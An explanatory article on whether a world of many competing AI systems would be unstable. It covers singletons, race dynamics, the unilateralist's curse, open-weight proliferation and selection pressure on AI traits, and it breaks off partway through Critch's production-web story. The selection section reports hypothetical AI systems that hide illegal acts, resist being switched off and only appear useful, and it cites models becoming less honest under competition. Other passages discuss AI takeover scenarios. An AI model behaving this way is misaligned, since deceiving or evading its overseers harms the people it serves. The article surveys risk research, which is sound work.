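# Multipolar AI outcomes: would many competing AI systems be unstable?

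## What a multipolar outcome is and why it might be unstable

A multipolar outcome is one in which several actors or AI systems hold advanced AI and none can impose its will on all the others. Its opposite is a singleton, a world order with one top-level decision-maker able to prevent threats to its own rule, which some writers call a unipolar outcome. Both terms are used in debates about what happens once machines match or exceed people at most intellectual work. If one company, state or machine pulls far ahead, the result depends almost entirely on its aims, but if several stay roughly level, the result also depends on how they treat one another. Many writers expect that second case to go badly because competition would spread dangerous systems, put cautious developers at a disadvantage and leave nobody able to stop it.

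The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this sense of "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a singleton two powers: it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a machine too strong for anyone to thwart, or a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom (1998) had already allowed, in an early mailing-list message, that a singleton might contain many independent minds. All the versions can solve global coordination problems, which every party would like to see solved but no party can solve alone.

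Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asks in its fifth chapter whether one AI project could win control of the world, and in its eleventh what follows if none does. In *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of the eleventh chapter for an online reading group, the researcher Katja Grace writes that a multipolar scenario may arise by itself, or people may create it deliberately for safety. She adds that either kind is harder to analyse than a singleton, because one has to know how the agents interact as well as what each of them wants. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) also distinguishes multipolar worlds by the number of agents, separating an "AI-oligopoly" of a few systems, which game theory can describe, from a "fully diluted" world of countless systems, where economics and evolutionary theory fit better.

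### Companies, states and AI systems

A world can be multipolar at the level of companies, states or AI systems acting on their own account, and unipolar at another of these levels. For example, five AI companies could compete under a single government. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, points out that copies of a single AI could together outperform all of humanity and still not act as a unit, because different owners would direct them to different ends. Conversely, Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes a population of agents that have all come to hold the same values, so copies of one model run by a hundred rival firms might amount to a single power if the copies pursued a common aim.

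Authors define the two outcomes at different levels, often without saying so. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the number of superintelligent AI systems that shape the future. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, counts nations instead, and calls an outcome multipolar if no nation gains a decisive advantage before the end of this century. In one of its examples, the nuclear-armed states agree to move all frontier development into a single inspected data centre. The essay classes this as multipolar because no nation dominates. Under Bostrom's definition, the joint project would be a singleton if it could enforce its rules on everyone. Some disagreements about which outcome is safer are partly about how to classify such cases.

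### What decides between one winner and several

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination, which would end the competition. Whether anyone gets one depends on how fast AI improves, how far ahead the leader is and how easily others can copy the leader.

Whether a leading AI project can escape its rivals depends on both the size of its lead and the speed of AI progress. In Grace's summary of the historical cases that Bostrom examined, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that size matters little if AI takes decades to pass from human level to far beyond it, but a great deal if it takes weeks. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* considers a scenario in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, round after round. It argues that the leader escapes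 its rivals only if its capability doubles in much less time than they need to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, as the essay assumes for current practice, a six-month lead amounts to one or two rounds. Progress will also flatten out if each improvement makes the next one harder. The essay suggests that this is probably the case, but acknowledges that there was no direct evidence.

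Copying can make it harder for one group to stay ahead. In a guest contribution to Grace's reading group, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread because a small group with an invention earns more by selling it than by keeping it to itself, and that large groups soon overtake small ones. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

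Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the contest into one inequality. Let *A* be the time the leading AI needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, *D* the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the time by which the rival trails. A single winner emerges when

*A* < *L* + *D*.

If the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, a single winner is almost certain. If they average 15, 30 and 3, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3 percent. The time an AI takes to become dangerous cancels out of the inequality because the model assumes it is the same for both sides. Faster progress favours a single winner in this model only if it shortens attacks more than it shortens defences and lags.

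### Equilibrium, externality and hazard

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each actor, in which no actor would gain by changing only their own choice. For example, when a whole concert audience stands, nobody sees better than if all had stayed seated, but anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. Everyone therefore keeps standing, even though they would all rather sit. Game theory has many such cases, in which arrangements persist although every participant dislikes them.

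An externality is a harm that an actor's choice imposes on others and that the actor therefore ignores. A household with a smoky stove gets all of the warmth but breathes only a little of the smoke. Similarly, an AI developer that cuts a month of safety testing gains a month, while most of the harm from a failure would fall on people outside the company.

The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A light bulb with a 5 percent chance of failing in any month will probably work tonight, but its chance of lasting five years is below 5 percent.

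### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting instability has no single standard text, so the version below combines arguments from different writers.

1. Many actors become able to build advanced AI. Research gets published, staff change employers, chips get cheaper, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter. Bostrom thought that if most of the necessary insights were public, a small team might add the last ones, and that governments would struggle to trace a project designed for secrecy. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, draws the consequence that a low enough threshold would bring forth numerous independent systems.

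2. Someone then builds any viable design. A design is viable if someone can build and afford it and if it brings its builder enough profit or power to be worth the trouble. A developer that refuses to build a dangerous but lucrative system does not remove it from the world, because the opportunity passes to the next developer. One willing builder is enough.

3. Competition rewards speed over caution. Safety work takes time and computing power that a rival can spend on getting ahead. The pull is strongest where people expect the winner to keep permanent control, since second place is then worth nothing. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* observes that racing matters much less if several systems are going to coexist anyway, because a developer that arrives some months late loses only market share. How hard rivals race therefore depends partly on whether they believe a singleton is coming.

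4. The systems that spread are those that compete best, not those that serve people best. This is selection pressure, and it needs no ill will from anyone. An AI that puts all its resources into expansion will outgrow one that sets some aside to help people, even if both started out with good intentions. Bostrom's account of an economy of competing machine minds is a well-known version of the idea.

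5. Nobody inside the competition can stop it. An actor that halts alone gives up its place, and the others carry on, so racing is an equilibrium in the sense of the standing audience. A common rule binding every competitor would change that, but a multipolar world has no one with the power to impose it. Bostrom lists arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space and harmful evolutionary trends among the problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers share the top level.

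The argument depends heavily on the fifth step. If the competitors could agree on a common rule and enforce it, they could prevent some viable designs from being built, remove the reward for haste and restrict which systems spread, even if hundreds of actors had the skill to build them. The second step is a stronger claim than it looks, because it covers every viable design, not just most. The fourth step needs time, because selection works over many rounds of copying and replacement and would have little effect if the contest ended early. Opponents of the whole argument, including Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, reply that several powers are probably safer for humanity than one.

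### Three meanings of "unstable"

People who call a multipolar world unstable may mean that it would not last. Matolcsi (2026), in *pause at least after unipolarity*, argues that the alternative to eventual unipolarity is for hostile powers to keep aiming weapons at each other forever, with ever better AI, without any of them gaining and using a decisive lead. He finds that unlikely and expects a treaty, a victorious country or an AI takeover to end the rivalry. The Astral Codex Ten essay *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes how the rivalry might end. Whoever reaches superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it before the advantage fades, and whoever is about to come second has an equally strong incentive to disrupt the contest before then. The essay compares this to the late 1940s, when the United States had nuclear weapons and could see that the Soviet Union soon would.

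Others mean that such a world drifts, with no one controlling its direction. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Critch calls the mechanism a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that depends little on which agents carry out which parts of it. He gives wars and economies as examples. If one firm in a competitive industry closes, another takes over its share of the work and the industry continues in the same direction. A drifting world can look orderly for a long time, with contracts honoured and no fighting, while people's influence over it shrinks.

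In a third usage the arrangement does last, but at high risk. Here the balance of power holds year after year, and every year carries some chance of a war, an engineered plague or an AI system out of control. If the hazard is constant at *h* per year, the chance of getting through *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *e*^(−*ht*).

A risk of 1 percent a year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a century, while a risk of 0.1 percent a year leaves about a 90 percent chance. People living through any one decade would find it hard to tell which of the two risks they faced.

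These meanings lead to different worries, which partly exclude one another. If a rivalry collapses into a singleton within five years, risk doesn't build up over a century, and the danger is in how the collapse happens. A treaty against surprise attack might prevent a war but do nothing about drift. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for taking multipolar futures more seriously, lists constant takeover attempts, the spread of civilisation-threatening weapons and coordination failures as separate fears. Rebutting one of these doesn't necessarily rebut the others.

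### What each kind of evidence can show

Conceptual argument can show how the five steps connect and which assumptions they need, but not how likely the steps are. *Paths to singleton*, which maps the routes from an AI takeoff to one power or several, states that it is "not an empirical investigation". The probabilities that some writers give are personal judgements. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, for example, gives 25 percent to a multipolar outcome, 17 percent to a unipolar one and 58 percent to existential catastrophe, with no data behind the figures.

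Formal models make assumptions explicit and can overturn intuitions. For example, the length of the takeoff cancels out of the inequality above. The models are most useful for the third and fifth steps, where we can calculate when an actor gains by rushing and when an agreement to slow down would hold. But their results are only as reliable as their inputs, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that nobody can assign precise values to the inputs they use.

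Experiments can show whether people in a simulated race cut corners, and whether AI systems that compete or watch one another pick up bad habits. Experimenters can change one condition at a time, which is impossible with historical cases. But the players risk small sums or their reputations, not their countries, and the AI systems tested are weaker than the ones the argument is about. Surveys show what experts expect, but on a question with no precedent, the experts may all make the same mistakes.

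The historical record is evidence on the first, second and fifth steps: how fast dangerous technologies spread, whether anyone left a profitable one unbuilt, and whether rivals ever stopped together. It shows what people did when the stakes were real, but readers draw opposite conclusions from it. In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, one participant notes that the territory of the Holy Roman Empire held about 300 sovereign states in 1648 and holds about seven today, which looks like a trend towards unipolarity. Another recalls that around 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted a global war, a world government or a collapse of population by 2000, and none of them happened. A period without disaster is even weaker evidence about a persistent hazard. Since 1949 the world has had at least two nuclear powers and no nuclear war between them, but if the risk of such a war were 1 percent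 a year, a period that long without one would still occur nearly half the time.

The most direct evidence on the third step is how AI companies and governments have behaved, because they are the actual competitors. But this evidence covers only a few years, and motives are hard to infer. A company that delays a model because it lacks chips looks much like one that delays it out of caution, and either may prefer to give caution as the reason.

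## Why many builders might leave no workable design unbuilt

If enough actors can build a viable design, the second step of the argument says, at least one of them will. Much of its appeal is arithmetic. Suppose that *n* actors could each build a risky system, that each does so with probability *p*, and that no actor's decision affects another's. The probability that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one builds is

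1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5 percent, the probability that at least one actor builds is 5 percent with one actor, 23 percent with five and 64 percent with twenty. The figure for twenty actors would fall to 5 percent if each were about twenty times less likely to build. Persuasion also achieves less as the number of actors grows. Halving *p* to 2.5 percent cuts the probability from 64 to 40 percent with twenty actors, but with two hundred it stays above 99 percent.

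Real actors differ in caution, and the least cautious matter most. If nineteen actors each have a 1 percent chance of building a design and one has a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one builds it is 59 percent. Without the least cautious actor, it is 17 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of those programmes had no prospect of building a frontier system, and *n* should include only the actors able to build the design in question.

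### When decisions are linked

Developers read the same research and may answer to the same government, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent. If all twenty follow one shared judgement, either all build or none do, and the chance that anyone builds stays at 5 percent. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the evidence makes a system look safe. If it does, each developer builds with probability one half, and otherwise nobody builds. Each developer is still 5 percent likely to build, but the chance that at least one does levels off at 10 percent as the number of developers grows.

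| Actors | Independent decisions | Partly shared judgement | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 5% |

Links between developers can also raise the probability that someone builds, since an opportunity that one developer refuses passes to the next. If exactly one of the twenty always takes it, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each has a 5 percent chance of building, but someone is certain to build. With each developer's chance fixed at 5 percent, the probability that at least one builds can therefore range from 5 to 100 percent, depending on how their decisions are linked.

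Rivalry may change *p* itself. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that thinks its rival is less careful than itself moves sooner if it expects a catastrophe to be worse. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) finds that states that consider ruin worse than losing the race may prefer a moratorium out of self-interest, in which case all of them might refrain together.

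### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all builders want what is best for everyone, the one with the most optimistic estimate of a design's value may build it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who share this aim but judge the value of an act differently. In one example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and releases them, so the temperature falls for all twenty.

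In their model, an act has a true value *V* for the common good, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of *N* actors perceives *V* plus a random error and goes ahead if the sum is positive. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. A single actor then mistakes a harmful act for a good one with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the probability that at least one of them does so is

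1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

This is the earlier formula, where *p* is now the probability of an honest misjudgement. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single actor wrongly judges the value to be positive 16 percent of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors and 97 percent with twenty. This happens even though no actor in the model is biased towards action, because the highest estimate moves further from the truth as the group grows, even as the average gets closer. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

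*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the unilateralist's curse to AI. According to the paper, even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide for everyone by going ahead. The prospect of profit makes this worse, because developers who expect to gain personally will go ahead with less optimism about safety.

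As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's excess of action. They describe several ways to do it:

- The actors can pool their evidence and reasoning, although disagreement often survives full discussion.
- Each can ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In an example where true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, an actor with one counterpart should proceed only if its estimate exceeds 0.54. With three counterparts, the threshold is 1.
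- Each can keep its own opinion but leave the decision to the group, through existing law, a majority vote or a guess at how such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would help, because one person's errors are as likely to be too low as too high.

Deference is hard to arrange between countries. Even if every developer obeys national law, the country with the most favourable view of the technology decides for the rest. The principle is also meant for people who act for the common good, so a company that wants market share has no reason of its own to follow it. The curse can also work in reverse when any one party can block an initiative. If a treaty needs the consent of twenty states and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the treaty has a 64 percent chance of failing.

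Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its objection on their concession. The objection is weakest for irreversible acts, where one bad outcome can outweigh many good ones. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect all agents, because those who know they are fallible act more cautiously. That is right, and it is why the thresholds above rise with the number of actors. But to set such a threshold, a developer has to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and competitors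 often hide this.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some actors would knowingly cause great harm, or accept a high risk of it to gain an advantage. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

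The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot monitor people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many actors want money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. These are close to the conditions under which the arithmetic of many builders applies, because nobody can reliably block a builder and at least one actor always has a *p* above zero.

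Bostrom illustrates the danger with an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and he thinks humanity was lucky that they do. The danger in his example is that the bomb is cheap and easy to make, but he also describes vulnerabilities that involve only a few powerful actors with strong incentives to do damage. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be one. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take more risk.

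Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis therefore supports the second step only conditionally. If a black ball exists and many actors can reach it, voluntary restraint will not be enough. He argues that general protection would require much more effective policing and global governance, and acknowledges that a despot could also use both.

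### Systems that nobody decided to build

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe how a dangerous design could also arise without any builder choosing it. They call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop it. In their example, Group A deploys a powerful system that manages the development of machine-learning software. The system is not prepotent because it lacks one key ability. At about the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm, which Group A's system finds and uses to acquire the missing ability.

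Neither group built the resulting system alone, and neither checked whether people could survive it. Critch and Krueger think such a system would probably be dangerous by default, because people need temperature, air, water and food within a narrow range, and most large changes to the planet would push conditions outside it. They compare the groups' incentives to those of countries that keep emitting carbon, and call the accumulation of risky components "AI pollution". They present this as a possibility to guard against, not a forecast. As a safeguard, they propose assessing what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination. This is a large task, since even twenty published components form 190 pairs.

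### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A developer that keeps them private and sells access over the internet runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, block a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. It loses that control if it publishes the weights. They are an ordinary file, so anyone who downloads them can easily copy them, store them offline and alter them, for instance by training the model to ignore its safeguards. The copies still work if the developer deletes the original, and nobody knows how many there are.

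*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the release of a model's weights irreversible proliferation. Release also spares everyone else the expense of training, so they need only the hardware to run or modify the model. One developer's decision to publish can therefore raise *n* for every system that others could make from the model. How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best private ones.

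### Expensive chips and falling costs

The most obvious objection to the second step is that very few actors can afford to build frontier AI. Training a leading model takes many advanced chips and a lot of money, so *n* may be five or ten, but the argument works only if *n* is in the hundreds. With so few builders, a small *p* keeps the total risk modest, and a government can find them all.

The usual reply is that the cost of any given capability falls over time. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed level of image-recognition performance every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates would halve the cost about every six and a half months, or cut it roughly 160-fold in four years. The cost of one standard image-recognition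 task fell by close to that much. Training a system to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Language models show a similar pattern. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) reports that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited resources that reached frontier-level reasoning through much more efficient training.

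The biggest spenders usually stay ahead even as costs fall. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", which lets more actors reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which gives a better model for the same spending. Because the biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect, dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in their models and spread later. The bottleneck therefore keeps *n* small for the newest designs, but only delays its growth for any particular design. The delay is useful if the leaders report what they find and governments use the time to prepare defences. It is much less useful in fields such as biotechnology, where even a better model may not help the defender enough.

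### Law, liability and the possibility of a veto

Law can lower *p* for many actors at once. If builders must pay for the harm they cause, some designs stop being profitable. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability discourages moderate harms better than catastrophic ones. An outright ban can go further within one country, but it doesn't stop developers elsewhere.

A few governments acting together might still be able to veto the most dangerous projects. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to hide and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that verification has worked in the past under those conditions. This seriously challenges the second step as long as superintelligence requires an enormous data centre. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will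 eventually make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware, even if states agree on a verifiable limit. On that view, a veto is easiest to enforce early, when there is also likely to be the least evidence of danger.

### Everything possible, or everything profitable?

The second step is much more plausible in its weak form, that someone will build everything profitable, counting power as a kind of profit, which is what "viable" means here. People sometimes put it in a strong form, that someone will build everything possible. This is almost certainly false, because there are far more possible AI designs than anyone has the chips or money to try, and most would be of no use to their builders.

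The arithmetic does not support even the weak form. As *n* grows, the probability that someone builds approaches certainty only if *np*, the expected number of builders, grows without limit. If *p* falls as fast as *n* rises, *np* stays constant. This could happen in a market with room for one product, where each firm may be less inclined to enter when it sees more competitors. If each of *n* firms enters independently with probability 1/*n*, the chance that at least one enters approaches about 63 percent as *n* grows.

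Developers who build only what they expect to be profitable could still build catastrophic systems. A system that would kill its own builder is a bad investment, but a developer who wrongly believes it is safe will still expect a profit. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If most of the harm would fall on other people, a developer could expect a profit even while understanding the danger.

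Both forms leave open when a technology will be developed. Bostrom points out that even if people are bound to develop every technology they can, the order still matters, because defences may arrive before the weapons they protect against. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else will build the system anyway, because a developer whose work made no difference to the date would be wasting money, and even a one-month delay could matter if the danger lasts until defences are ready.

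## Which AI systems competition would favour

The fourth step of the argument is that once developers have built many AI systems, the most competitive ones will spread, whether or not they are good for people, and others will disappear. When a system earns more than its rivals, its earnings pay for more copies, and other developers imitate it.

Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which rejects the assumption that evolution leads towards better forms of life. Humans play, make music and enjoy company because those traits once helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, or at least did them little harm. Among digital minds competing for computing power, the same traits might use up resources without giving any advantage. In one of his scenarios, minds save resources by gradually replacing their own functions with standard modules, until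 nothing conscious is left. In another, they stay conscious but give up everything except work, because minds that only work outcompete those that use resources for leisure. Bostrom argues that in some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes, by changing which traits give an advantage.

### An economy of copyable workers

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, as Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom assumes that cheap machines that can replace human workers arrive quickly, in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work. If the machine costs a dollar an hour, the wage for that job falls to about a dollar, even if nobody can live on it. So far, machines have mostly raised wages by making workers more productive, but Bostrom expects them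 to lower wages once they can do the whole job. The owners of capital, which includes the machines, would then receive all the income.

The new workers, whether software copies of human brains or AI systems built from scratch, could multiply quickly, because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. If every new mind could draw on a common pool of resources, the lineages that copied themselves most would make up a growing share of the population, and the population would grow until each mind had barely enough. Settling space would only postpone this. One participant in Grace's reading group points out that the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while its population can grow exponentially.

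*Superintelligence 18*, which covers the next part of the chapter, describes what life might be like for these workers. An owner could copy a trained worker for one task, delete the copy afterwards, and choose minds that liked this arrangement. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a reprinted excerpt from the chapter, Bostrom argues that owners could adjust a digital worker's mood directly and would pick whichever mood made it most productive. That mood might be joyful eagerness or constant anxiety about making mistakes, and he stresses that we do not know which. In the longer run, the most efficient designs might feel neither pleasure nor pain, or might not be conscious at all.

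Several economists and commentators are less pessimistic. Tyler Cowen, an economist whom Grace quotes, expects that machines will always complement some people, who will become rich and employ others in personal services. Comparative advantage implies that people can gain from trade even with machines that are better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. Grace thinks people could do well without wages if they own some capital, keep most of it and don't multiply too fast. People who own nothing would depend on others sharing with them. The economist Robin Hanson disputes that poor digital workers would be miserable, because they would not have to feel pain, hunger or cold and could have surroundings that we would call luxurious.

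Another participant in the reading group proposed a way to stop population growth from impoverishing everyone. Each lineage of copies would have a fixed number of votes and a basic income, and would have to support its own members. A critic replied that lineages that spent less on competing would need protection from those that spent more, and that an authority strong enough to protect them would be a singleton.

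### Three conditions for natural selection

Bostrom's account assumes a particular kind of economy. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a more general case. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on any population that meets three conditions, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits. AI systems will differ because companies, armies and private users want them for different purposes and give them different goals and limits.
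- **Retention.** Each generation resembles the one before. Developers modify existing models, reuse designs and data that worked, and imitate their rivals. Selection does not require exact copies.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others. Users adopt systems that are cheaper, more accurate or easier to use, and drop the rest.

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for rivals such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

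The Price equation expresses these conditions mathematically. It gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δ*Z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / *W*.

Here *z* is the level of the trait in one system, such as its willingness to break rules, and *Z* is the average across all systems. Similarly, *w* is the number of successors a system leaves, and *W* is the average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors, and zero if all systems are alike or spread equally fast. The other term, E(*w*Δ*z*), averages the differences between systems and their successors, and it can cancel the covariance if successors retain the trait poorly. The equation doesn't refer to genes, so it applies to software as well as animals. Whether harmful traits will spread depends on the sign of the covariance.

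Hendrycks expects competition to favour traits he calls selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its own AI not to get caught. The rival's system has the same legal options, plus any illegal ones it can hide. An AI that a company's daily operations depend on will probably outlast one that staff can easily switch off, and one that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds the case of an AI that helps people build successors that are more intelligent but less well understood.

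Hendrycks compares two game-playing programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, taught itself to play several games, but its decisions are much harder to explain. The comparison shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance. It is weaker evidence that they would accept deception, because a company that catches its AI deceiving it has a good reason to replace the AI, while opacity may cause the company few problems from day to day.

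### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that two versions of an AI system share a market. The faster version starts with 1 percent, and each year its size relative to the other grows by 10 percent. Its share after *t* years is

*s*(*t*) = 0.01 × 1.1^*t* / (0.99 + 0.01 × 1.1^*t*).

After ten years it still has less than 3 percent, and few people would notice it. It overtakes the other version after about 48 years and has 93 percent by year 75. A tax could reduce its advantage, and a ban could keep it out of some countries.

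| Years | No rule | Tax halves the advantage | Tax cancels the advantage | Ban in half the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 10% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| 50 | 54% | 10% | 1% | 37% |
| 75 | 93% | 28% | 1% | 86% |

An annual tax of about 9 percent of the faster version's capacity would cancel its advantage, and a ban that everyone obeyed would remove the faster version from the market. But a ban in half the market delays the faster version by only about seven years, because it halves that version's starting share without changing its growth rate. Meanwhile, the share of the world market held by countries with the ban falls from half to about 7 percent. A rule that covers only some competitors can therefore come to govern a small part of the economy.

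The slower version can lose nearly all its share and still grow. If it grows by 3 percent a year, it will be about nine times its original size when its share has fallen to 7 percent. Whether this harms anyone depends on what a small share can buy and whether the majority leaves the minority's property alone.

The time scale could be much shorter. If the faster version gained 10 percent a month, it would overtake in four years. Hendrycks stresses that selection depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many in the time humans need for one. However, the calculation assumes that the advantage lasts. A rival that copied it after ten years would keep over 97 percent of the market. But if the advantage came from a harmful trait, imitation would spread it through the whole market even sooner.

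### Developers and buyers as breeders

People decide which AI systems to train, buy and copy, so the process may resemble breeding more than natural selection. Dogs descend from wolves, but most are friendly because people kept the friendly ones. Customers who refuse to buy deceptive AI systems likewise leave those systems with fewer successors. Developers can also retrain each generation to remove a trait they dislike, a more direct method than animal breeders have. The term E(*w*Δ*z*) would include the effect of this retraining. Human control over selection and retraining is a good reason to doubt that the three conditions alone make selfish AI inevitable.

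Buyers' choices offer less protection against harmful traits that buyers cannot see or do not mind. In experiments, models trained to compete for an audience became less honest, which suggests that customers do not reliably weed out deception. Buyers may also want systems that harm other people, just as a guard dog that bites the neighbours may suit its owner. And the people in charge may stop paying attention. Hendrycks expects companies to remove human checks after months without a visible mistake, and later to let AI systems design their own successors. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that if the relation between humans and advanced AI came to resemble domestication, humans would be the domesticated partner.

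### Whether aligned systems can compete equally well

Selection cannot work against AI systems that serve people if those systems grow as fast as the others. According to *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019), this would require that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of influence. An unaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. For example, if such an AI would reinvest all its profits for fifty years, people could have their own AI do the same and spend the proceeds afterwards.

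Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that people make mistakes. An AI that defers to its users may have to follow poor instructions or pass up a plan they cannot understand, while an unaligned AI can use any plan that works. Christiano replied that users do not have to give detailed instructions, because they can ask an AI to acquire influence for them and make sure they stay in control of it. He conceded that this does not help when people fail to use the opportunity, for example by handing their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

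If aligned systems are less competitive, their long-run market share depends on whether they suffer a one-time loss or grow more slowly every year. Suppose they start with half the market. If they lose a tenth of their capacity once, their share falls to 47 percent and stays there. If they grow 1 percent a year more slowly than the rest, it falls to 32 percent after 75 years and 12 percent after 200. A fixed delay for safety tests before each release leaves a developer a constant distance behind, whereas a company that waits for human approval of every business decision may grow more slowly year after year.

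### The production web

Selection can also act on companies. Critch's first story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* goes as follows:

1. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and several companies turn it into software that can do most of a manager's job.
2. Companies that do not use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.
3. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade increasingly with one another. They become a "production web" that can operate without input from anyone else.
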